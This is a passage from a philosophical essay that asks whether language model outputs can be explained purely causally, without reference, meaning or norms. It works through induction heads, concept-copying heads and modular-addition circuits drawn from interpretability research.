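# Explaining language model outputs without appeal to reference, meaning or norms

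## What an explanation without semantic words would have to do

A large language model is a program that calculates a probability for every piece of text that might come next, using the input text and a long list of numbers fixed by training. Researchers nonetheless explain the behaviour of these models in words that people ordinarily use about one another. They say that a model knows a fact, has an internal state that stands for a place, or has made a mistake. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such words belong in the explanation or whether a purely causal account could do without them.

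Suppose a model receives the words "Dallas is a city in the state of" and gives its highest probability to "Texas". We could explain this output by listing the arithmetic that leads from the numbers encoding the sentence to the number assigned to "Texas". We could also say that the model knows where Dallas is. The first explanation makes no reference to a city, but for a large model it would include billions of operations, while the second is a short sentence that describes none of them. Whether the first makes the second unnecessary depends on what we want an explanation to do.

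### From a sentence to a probability

The program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own stored weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum, so its output is *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with the input.

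*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the dominant design is the transformer, whose central innovation is attention. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much each earlier position matters and adds together information from those positions in those proportions. Many heads do this in parallel in every layer. This is how the activations at "of", the last word of the Dallas sentence, come to depend on "Dallas", seven places earlier. The final layer yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability distribution, P(next token | all the tokens so far).

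A language model outputs only a probability distribution over the next token. Separate software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish the model from the system built around it, which produces whole texts and may use tools. An explanation of the model can leave much about the system unexplained.

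Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next, over text that often runs to trillions of words, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good responses and on human rankings of its outputs. The ranking stage favours answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the pretraining stage that a model only predicts tokens, and so that talk of its knowledge must be empty. This conclusion ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point is a reason not to dismiss semantic words quickly, but it gives no positive reason to use them.

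To learn how a model turns input into output, researchers look for features, directions or patterns in its activations that they can treat as single units. Grammatical number is one example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can collect activations from many sentences with singular and plural subjects and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about number.

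A model's activations may carry information that the model doesn't use. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond made no use of it. Researchers therefore also change an internal value during a run and watch what happens to the output. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

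### Reference, meaning and norms

Semantic words, such as "refers to", "means", "represents" and "false", describe what something is about or whether it is true. Normative words, such as "correct", "error", "malfunction" and "rational", describe whether an event meets a standard. Someone might try to explain a model's outputs without any of these words, but a reason to avoid one is not automatically a reason to avoid the others.

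Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world that it picks out. The theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam separate reference almost entirely from what a speaker understands. On these theories, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of uses that leads back to an original act of naming, even if the speaker knows next to nothing about the bearer. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models. On their view, the word "Dallas" in a model's output could refer to the city because the model belongs, in the relevant sense, to a community of speakers who already use the word that way. Someone who accepts this can say that the model's words refer without claiming anything about what the model understands. Conceptual role semantics, by contrast, allows a word to have meaning without referring to anything.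 It holds that a word's meaning lies in its inferential ties to other words, so "perpetual motion machine" can mean something although no such machines exist.

Norms are distinct from both reference and meaning. A heart with a leaking valve is malfunctioning, though nobody thinks a heart is about anything. Conversely, a tree's rings carry information about its age but cannot be wrong about it.

The normative word "error" can mean a missed prediction or a false statement, and in the Dallas sentence the second meaning depends on which Dallas the sentence refers to. If the model had ranked "Georgia" first, every multiplication would still have been carried out correctly, and we would call the answer wrong because Dallas is in Texas. But Georgia also has a small city called Dallas, and in an article about that city "Georgia" would be both true and the token that training would have rewarded.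 The two meanings can also conflict, since in a novel with invented geography the rewarded token might be false.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical state that has causal effects, from its content, which is what that state is said to be about. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the Dallas case, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations at the position of the word "Dallas" in some middle layer. The content, if there is one, would be the city, or perhaps the fact that it lies in Texas.

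Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has often failed to distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle, the part of the network that carries it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post for researchers in the field, collects examples of the word "feature" from an influential 2020 paper on image models by Olah and colleagues. In one passage, weights connect features, so the features are inside the network. In another, neurons recognise features related to dogs, so the features are in the image. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend separating the two senses because they belong to different inquiries. One is about which contents a model has learned to represent, for instance facts about cities or only facts about how words are distributed. The other is about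 which parts of the network serve as vehicles, single neurons or directions spread over many of them.

The distinction matters for interpreting experiments, because an intervention acts only on a vehicle. When a researcher reports having changed a model's representation of Dallas, the experiment changed some numbers. The claim that those numbers represent Dallas needs its own support. Williams and colleagues think that content belongs in an explanation because it makes sense of "the cascade of causal interactions between vehicles". They do not suggest that content is an additional cause. The disagreement starts over what "making sense" means and whether an explanation without it would be worse.

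### Mechanisms and functional roles

Two styles of explanation seem to do without content. The first describes mechanisms, which Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. One of their examples is a sodium channel in a nerve cell. A spreading change in voltage repels positive charges in a spiral stretch of the channel protein. The spiral rotates and opens a pore. Other parts of the protein bend into the pore, where their charges allow sodium through, and the sodium ions that enter raise the voltage inside the cell. Each stage produces the next, so a description that skips a stage leaves a gap in the explanation. The description doesn't include anything that the channel or the voltage is about.

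The level of detail such an account needs depends on the field. Machamer and colleagues observe that molecular biologists do not usually go down to the level of quantum mechanics to explain a chemical bond. Similarly, a mechanistic explanation of a language model need not go down to single multiplications. It usually identifies a circuit, a subset of the network that causes one behaviour, and it may stop at attention heads that move information from one position to another. Williams and colleagues add that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions serve different aims.

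Machamer and colleagues also note that biologists use words like "transcription" and "translation" to stand for many steps of a mechanism. Both words come from work with languages, but biologists don't use them to mean that a cell understands its genes. A semantic word in a mechanistic account can thus be shorthand for steps that its user could spell out. "This state represents Texas" may be shorthand of that kind, or it may mean something that any purely causal description would leave out. The definition of a mechanism will not settle which is true, because mechanists have mostly declined to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*.

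A functional-role explanation accounts for a state by its causes and effects, whatever the state is made of. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), the classic source, starts with the example of an assembly line, which can make a product because each station can do a simpler task and the stations work in a certain order. Cummins says that a part *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and the analysis adequately accounts for the capacity to ψ partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how blood transports oxygen and food.

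Cummins adds that an analysis explains more when the component capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity under study and different from it in type, and when the organisation connecting them is correspondingly complex. If an explanation of why a model names the right state posits a part that knows which state each city is in, it assigns the original capacity to a component and so explains very little by this standard. Attention heads that copy vectors from place to place are a better start, because copying is simpler than knowing which state a city is in and different in kind.

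There is a stronger doctrine with a similar name. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, separates functional analysis, which is a way of explaining, from metaphysical functionalism, the claim that a mental state simply is a state with a certain causal role. He illustrates the latter with a Coke machine. One could playfully call its two internal states desires for two different sums of money, but the machine's table says everything there is to say about them in terms of coins going in, Cokes and change coming out, and each state's relation to the other. The general recipe is to take a theory, replace its mental terms by variables and assert that something fits. For the Dallas output a toy version would be:

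There are an x₁ and an x₂ such that the token "Dallas" causes x₁, x₁ together with the tokens "in the state of" causes x₂, and x₂ raises the probability of "Texas".

No semantic words remain in the sentence, which mentions the tokens "Dallas" and "Texas" but not the places. For Block's functionalists, inputs such as pinpricks and outputs such as cries connect a mental role to the world. A language model's inputs and outputs are words, so a role described this way connects only to text.

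Causal-role accounts of function also have trouble with norms. A heart makes thumping sounds as well as pumping blood, and a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may act as a one-way valve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* recounts the standard complaint that Cummins's account gives no principled way to call pumping the heart's function and the noise a side effect. Cummins accepted much of this, holding that which effects count depends on which capacity the researcher wants to explain. His answer is consistent, but it makes "malfunction" depend on the researcher's interests too. Those who want a standard independent of those interests turn to selected functions, the effects for which evolution, learning or training kept a part. Neander (2017) argues that these normative functions can matter to an explanation of how bodies and brains operate,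 even though they lack the relevant causal efficacy. If she is right, a complete list of the causes at work in a system may still not fully explain how it works.

### Four tests of completeness

The word "complete" hides several demands. One can ask of any account of a model's output whether:

1. it fixes the output, so that the input and the account together yield the probabilities that the model gave;
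2. it predicts the effects of interventions on internal values;
3. it predicts outputs on new inputs;
4. it answers the question as it was asked.

The weights and the architecture together determine the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how unusual it is for a science that researchers can observe every value in a network exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, yet still not understand the network. No party to the dispute thinks that content is needed to complete the arithmetic. If an explanation only had to determine the output, the arithmetic would be enough and the dispute would be settled.

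Anyone who has a model's weights can find the effect of an intervention, or the output on a new input, by changing a value or typing a new sentence and running the model. But this produces the result rather than predicting it, and a prediction has to be shorter than the run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an ideal pendulum, for which an equation and a starting position replace an endless table of observations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by the same pair, also ties good explanation to compression that exploits regularities. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Millière and Buckner, in their 2024 paper, call a complete mathematical description of a model useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts. This is too strong if it means that the description leaves the output undetermined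 in any case, but fair if it means that the description does not show which of its billions of terms made the difference.

Interventions can distinguish between accounts that predict all the same ordinary outputs. Suppose one account says that the model completes a stock phrase in which "Texas" tends to follow "Dallas", and another says that the word "Dallas" produces an internal state on which many different completions depend. Both lead us to expect "Texas", but they lead us to expect different results if a researcher replaced the activations at "Dallas" with those from a sentence about Chicago and then let the text continue in several ways. This idea of causation comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while every other variable stays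 fixed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a related demand into their notion of explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's own activations, so matching the outputs alone is not enough. Because this standard compares numbers with numbers, an explanation could meet it without mentioning content. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use semantic terms to describe what researchers are trying to extract. They call it computations over representations, and they say that representations are about something.

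"It knows where Dallas is" works well for predicting how a model will respond to new inputs. Before anyone has looked inside the model, it gives us reason to expect that the model will also answer when the question is in French, and that it will put a low probability on "yes" when asked whether Dallas is in Ohio. It doesn't specify which activations to change or the exact probability of any output. Its predictions can also fail, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the success of language models is often brittle and that a superficial change of phrasing can make performance collapse. Our expectations about what "knows" implies come from people, who seldom forget where a city is when the question is reworded. A causal account would do better if it predicted where the success stops as well as where it holds. Checking whether it does requires examining the particular mechanisms involved.

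The

 requirement to answer the question as asked is the most contentious of the four. "Why did the model rank 'Texas' above 'Oklahoma'?" mentions only tokens, and a causal account can answer it. "Why did the model get Dallas right?" mentions a city and a standard. Someone who wants to avoid semantic words will divide the second question in two, using the mechanism to explain why the model produced the token and an atlas to show where Dallas is. This division seems harmless for one output, but it is less satisfactory for ten thousand cities because it doesn't explain why the outputs match the atlas every time. A defender of the division can reply that the training text came from people who knew where the cities were, which is also a causal explanation. But that explanation may have to mention what the text was about, and "knew" is already a semantic word.

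Another reason for caution about this test is that, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, the best explanation of a network depends on its audience's existing concepts and goals. Steering a model crudely, for example, takes less precision than guaranteeing its safety. If people find an answer unsatisfying until it mentions Dallas, the reason may lie with them rather than with the answer. Failing to answer a question in its own terms counts against an account only if the question was reasonable to ask of the model.

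### The main positions

On one view, content is an explanatory posit, so a state's being about Texas helps explain the output, much as an unobserved particle helps explain a track in a detector. On a second, talk of content is what Frances Egan calls a gloss, a commentary on a causal theory that isn't part of the theory. On a third, content is dispensable because the causal and formal properties of internal states already support the explanations the science needs, as Stephen Stich argued for psychology. On a fourth, content is just functional role, so a complete description of the role also describes the content.

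Defenders of the third and fourth positions could write the same account of the Dallas output, variable for variable, and disagree only about whether it omits content or states what content consists in. Block's objection to functionalism about pain is that something could, it seems, have the right causal role and yet not be a pain. Someone who finds it equally conceivable that a state could play the whole Texas role and be about nothing will think the account leaves something out. The functionalist will ask what is missing and which prediction it would change.

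The answer need not be the same for reference, meaning and norms. One could treat "refers to Dallas" as a gloss and still think that any account of a model's failures needs the word "error".

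## Copying repeated text

A string of random tokens is not about anything, which makes it a good first test for explanations without semantic words. Suppose the token "vel" is followed by "dop" in such a string, and many tokens later "vel" appears again as the most recent token. Transformers with at least two layers usually learn, early in training, to raise the probability that "dop" comes next, whatever the two tokens are. Researchers call the attention heads that produce this effect induction heads.

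### How an induction head works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the mechanism in small transformers that have two layers of attention heads and nothing else. Each head adds something to the vector at every position. It multiplies the vector at the current position *i* by one weight matrix to get a "query", and the vector at each position *j* up to that point by another matrix to get a "key". The score for taking information from *j* is the product of the two:

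score(i, j) = q_i · k_j, where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j.

The scores determine how much weight the head gives to information from each position, and researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. Two further matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head takes from those positions and adds at the current one.

In the string with "vel" and "dop", a head in the first layer attends at every position to the position just before it. At "dop", it takes the vector for "vel", transforms it and adds the result to the vector at "dop", which then depends on both tokens. The two contributions need not interfere, because a vector has hundreds of dimensions and the added vector can lie in directions that the encoding of "dop" hardly uses.

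The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from the directions the earlier head added to, so its key at "dop" depends on "vel". Its query at the end of the string depends on the token there, which is also "vel". Training has set the weights so that the attention score is high when these two tokens match, so the head attends to "dop". Its output matrices then use the part of the vector that encodes "dop" to raise the score for "dop" as the next token at the end of the string. If "vel" had not occurred before, the head would have attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing.

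A one-layer model cannot do this because its keys depend only on the token at their own position. It can raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but the increase cannot depend on what came before those tokens.

Elhage and colleagues write that the two-layer algorithm "knows how the token was previously used". We can say instead, without losing anything, that the key at each position depends on the preceding token. "The same token" is not a semantic phrase either, because tokens are entries in a numbered list and two occurrences are the same if they have the same number. Adding that the vector at "dop" represents the fact that "vel" came before it would not explain anything new, because that fact is about the input string, which the causal account already describes.

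### From two layers to forty

To find the heads involved, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head draws on the output of each first-layer head. In the model they analysed, only the keys of second-layer heads drew substantially on first-layer output, and only on that of a single head. (A software bug affected their original diagram of these connections, and they later published a corrected one.) They then ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times, so that the statistics of ordinary language could not help. The second-layer heads involved still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

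Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights directly. W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into output scores, so the product W_U W_O W_V W_E is a table of how much attending to any token raises the score of every token. A head that copies should have large positive numbers on the diagonal, which shows how much each token raises its own score. The sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, so they used the share of positive eigenvalues as a measure of copying, and a similar measure for matching. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. They ask whether this is circular, since they had picked out the heads by their strong connections. They answer that a strong connection could just as well have been negative. This seems right, though they concede that the measure is imperfect.

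*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period.

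Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In the models made only of attention heads, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each key mixed the key at its own position with the key at the position before. According to the proposed mechanism, a single layer should then be enough for an induction head, and one-layer models with this change did show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

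We can also use the mechanism to predict when copying will make a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues looked at the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After induction heads had formed, a model was better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at "Mrs Potter", because it now gave more probability to another "Dursley". They call this prediction incorrect, in the sense that it didn't match the next word in the text, though the heads did the same thing in both cases.

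### Behaviour and wiring

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. They repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times, and the head's matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the token induction would suggest comes next. The copying score measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much of the head's increase in the scores of a random sequence's tokens goes to the token it attends to. The definition doesn't mention an earlier head that supplies each token's predecessor, though one could instead define induction heads by that wiring.

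In small attention-only models the two criteria agree, since Olsson and colleagues found that both scores correlate well with measures computed from the weights alone. The circuit can also be quite simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for how an induction head emerged.

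This agreement does not hold in some other models. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second kind of wiring. An earlier head attends from the current "vel" to the previous "vel" and copies the previous one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This head meets the behavioural criterion for an induction head, but its keys do not carry the preceding token. Some models with more than 16 layers also have heads with high matching scores but negative copying scores, which means they lower the score of the token they attend to. One head in a 40-layer model had a matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. When Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German, this head mostly attended to the word whose translation came next.

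Defining induction heads by their behaviour is enough to predict that a repeated string will continue. Predicting which earlier head a researcher would have to remove to stop it requires knowing the wiring. *Making sense of transformer success* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the induction head as a mechanistic explanation of in-context learning. This is well supported for small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the heads in large models with other kinds of layers, so their account of those models mostly describes behaviour.

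### Learning from examples in the prompt

It is less clear how much of in-context learning these heads explain, partly because the term has two uses. Olsson and colleagues measure a general improvement in a model's predictions over the length of a text. Other researchers use the term for a model's ability to solve a new problem after a few solved examples in its prompt, such as pairs of opposites. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) cite Yin and Steinhardt as arguing that this second sort of learning depends mainly on "function vector" heads, whose outputs make a model carry out a task. If a researcher takes these outputs from a prompt full of opposites and inserts them elsewhere, the model produces an opposite there too.

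*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that disabled all the induction heads in three models while the models learned to predict synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else in it could also help predict the sequences. Disabling equal numbers of other heads had little effect.

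I would not expect these results to conflict, 

because the tasks differ.

Copying helps a model predict a synthetic sequence because the tokens to predict have usually appeared before. It helps less when the model has to give the opposite of a new word, because that opposite usually appears nowhere in the prompt. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* uses in-context learning as one of its cases and classifies explanations in this field along four axes, including scope of generalization. Anyone who claims that induction heads explain in-context learning needs to state the scope of that claim.

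### Copying words instead of tokens

Feucht and colleagues asked how a mechanism that copies single tokens could help with translation, where a word and its equivalent may have different numbers of tokens. They suspected that some heads copy whole words, and looked for them in Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their test used words and names that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left no earlier "waxwing" to copy. They then took one head's output in the intact prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the altered prompt. If the head copied only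 the next token, this should raise the probability of "w". They measured whether it raised the probability of "ax", one step later, and averaged the increase over 1,024 names to get a concept copying score. For the token copying score, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

Few heads scored highly on both token copying and concept copying. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads tended to attend to the end of the next word. In Llama-2, copying scores correlated with the corresponding attention patterns at 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. The largest effects on the second of two random tokens were at least three times smaller, so concept heads were not simply copying several tokens at once. But individual effects were tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2 raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten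 times the score of the runner-up.

The effects were much clearer when Feucht and colleagues disabled many heads together, replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated documents. They gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, with 1,024 prompts per task. Disabling Llama-2's top concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It lost that ability when they disabled its top token heads instead, though it could still copy English words and translate. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia gave less clear results. The two kinds of head were also less clearly separated for single-token words.

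With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2 paraphrased sentences it had been copying exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3, given a short Python loop to copy, rewrote it as a list comprehension, a more compact way of building the same list. Feucht and colleagues say that the models still copy the meaning, and compare them to patients with deep dyslexia, one of whom read "canary" as "parrot". These are selected examples, though, and Llama-2's paraphrase also dropped the words "not without pleasure". Like the patient, the models seem to preserve something close to the original meaning, but not always the meaning itself.

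### Same effects in place of same meaning

The strongest reason for talking about meaning here comes from an experiment with two translation prompts. Llama-2 was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian in one, and a different word from Japanese into Chinese in the other. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads from one translation prompt into another changed the output's language but not the word's meaning. They conclude that concept heads carry language-independent representations of meaning.

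We could describe the same result by its effects. Let a(s) be the outputs of the concept heads when the string to copy is *s*. Two strings *s* and *s′* belong to the same class if, for every context *c* in some chosen set,

P(next token | c, a(s)) ≈ P(next token | c, a(s′)).

The Spanish and English words for "child" would belong to the same class if their head outputs favoured the same Chinese word in the Chinese prompt, the same Italian word in the Italian prompt, and so on. The experiment tests part of this condition, and we can describe it without using "means" or "refers to". There is also a reason to expect such classes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a model learns to distinguish inputs only where the distinction helps it predict what comes next. They call the resulting groupings a form of conceptual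 understanding, but the point about training does not depend on that description.

The classes depend on which contexts someone chooses. If the contexts include requests to spell a word, no two synonyms will have the same effects. If they include only sentences about the weather, "hot" and "cold" may fall into one class. Choosing contexts so that the classes match a dictionary would make the explanation depend on meaning again. Starting from the heads avoids some of this, since the concept copying score uses only token probabilities, although someone must still decide which strings count as single words or names. The sign ≈ causes a smaller problem. A string can be close enough in its effects to two others that are not close enough to each other, so the classes may not have sharp boundaries, though those of synonymy are hardly sharper.

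The causal account has a more serious problem with prediction. Someone who thinks that the heads carry meanings can use a Finnish dictionary to predict what will happen with Finnish words before running anything. If classes of words are defined by their effects, each word has to be measured, unless closeness between the vectors turns out to predict the classes. Defenders of the causal account can also use the dictionary, as a record of which strings translators exchange for one another, because that is a fact about human behaviour and requires no theory of meaning. But they then have to explain why the model's classes agree with the translators', which is the same problem as explaining why a model's answers match an atlas.

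The description by effects also gives us no way to call a translation wrong. The Spanish word "embarazada" means "pregnant", though learners often take it to mean "embarrassed". If a model's heads treated it as the learners do, "embarazada" and "embarrassed" would have the same effects and so, by the definition, belong to the same class. We could still report that the model's class differs from the one Spanish speakers use. To say that the model has the word wrong, we would have to treat the speakers' usage as the standard. Someone who holds that meaning is conceptual role must likewise choose whether a word's role in the model or its role among speakers fixes its meaning.

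## Adding numbers

Unlike the correctness of a translation, the correctness of a sum does not depend on how people use words or symbols, once we have settled which numbers the symbols stand for. Very small networks can learn arithmetic, and researchers understand some of these networks almost completely. The example they use most is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. To add modulo 113, we add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

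### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The model takes three tokens, for *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It has attention heads and a layer of 512 simple units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

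The trained network turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the pair cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. When *k* is 1, the point for 55 lies 55 steps from zero, where each step is 1/113 of a full turn. Adding 71 moves it another 71 steps, past zero to 13. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, the network therefore needs no separate rule for taking remainders.

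No part of the network literally rotates. Instead, the heads and units approximate two identities from school trigonometry. If θ = w_k a and φ = w_k b are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

The last set of weights combines these values with a stored sine and cosine for each candidate answer *c*, which gives

score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

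Each α_k is the weight of one frequency in the sum. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At *k* = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 gets 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. But the same answer gets −0.99 at *k* = 35 and −0.42 at *k* = 52. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

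To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five significantly increased the loss, the error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the sines and cosines, and the network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These results are very strong evidence that the network depends on the quantities in the proposed explanation.

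The formula only approximates the network's scores, accounting for 95% of their variance. When the formula's values replaced those scores, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula describes a slightly better adder than the network. Calling the remaining 5% noise means comparing the network with a standard, but that standard can be a table of which token goes with which pair. Using the table doesn't require saying that the tokens stand for numbers.

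The network developed this mechanism gradually. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised its training pairs but failed on others. Its loss on both sets hardly changed during the next 8,000 passes. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the loss on the training pairs rose steadily over this period, which showed that the network was coming to depend on rotation for answers it had previously produced from memory. Its performance on new pairs improved only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the rest of the memorised solution.

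### Clocks and pizzas

Two fully trained networks can also give the same answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the mechanism just described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others, called Pizza networks, also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

The average of two points on a circle lies halfway along the straight line between them. Its direction from the centre, up to a half-turn, depends only on *a* + *b*. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and the network has to find out which line it is. It needs absolute values for this, which simple units compute easily, but it does not need to multiply its inputs. For a single circle, the scores in the two mechanisms are

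Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the average from the centre. It is the same for every *c*, so it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it shrinks to zero when *a* and *b* are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both averages fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network has to rely on other circles where those pairs are not opposite.

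Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the mechanisms apart. In a network whose attention they had fixed to be constant, the score of the correct answer varied with *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. This network got 32.8% of sums right when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. A standard transformer, which used the Clock, got 100% with three. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

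Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one mechanism to the other by varying how much of the normal attention they kept, and the transition was fairly sharp. Many networks used neither mechanism. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later analysis.

Clock and Pizza networks rank the same answer first for every pair of numbers, but they give it different probabilities, so they don't quite compute the same function. "Adds modulo 59" describes what they have in common because it leaves out the probabilities.

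The mechanisms differ less when we describe them in less detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings led to different circuits, and that networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers did. It proposes that they nevertheless share a more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes this algorithm as a divide-and-conquer method that approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says, for example, that if a number below 35 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 17. Similarly, each frequency in a network favours a scattered group of answers, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure.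 But to predict which pairs a network would do worse on if it lost a circle, we would still need to know which version it used.

### Sums in language models

Networks trained only on modular addition might be a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar mechanisms in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They used the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these right, respectively.

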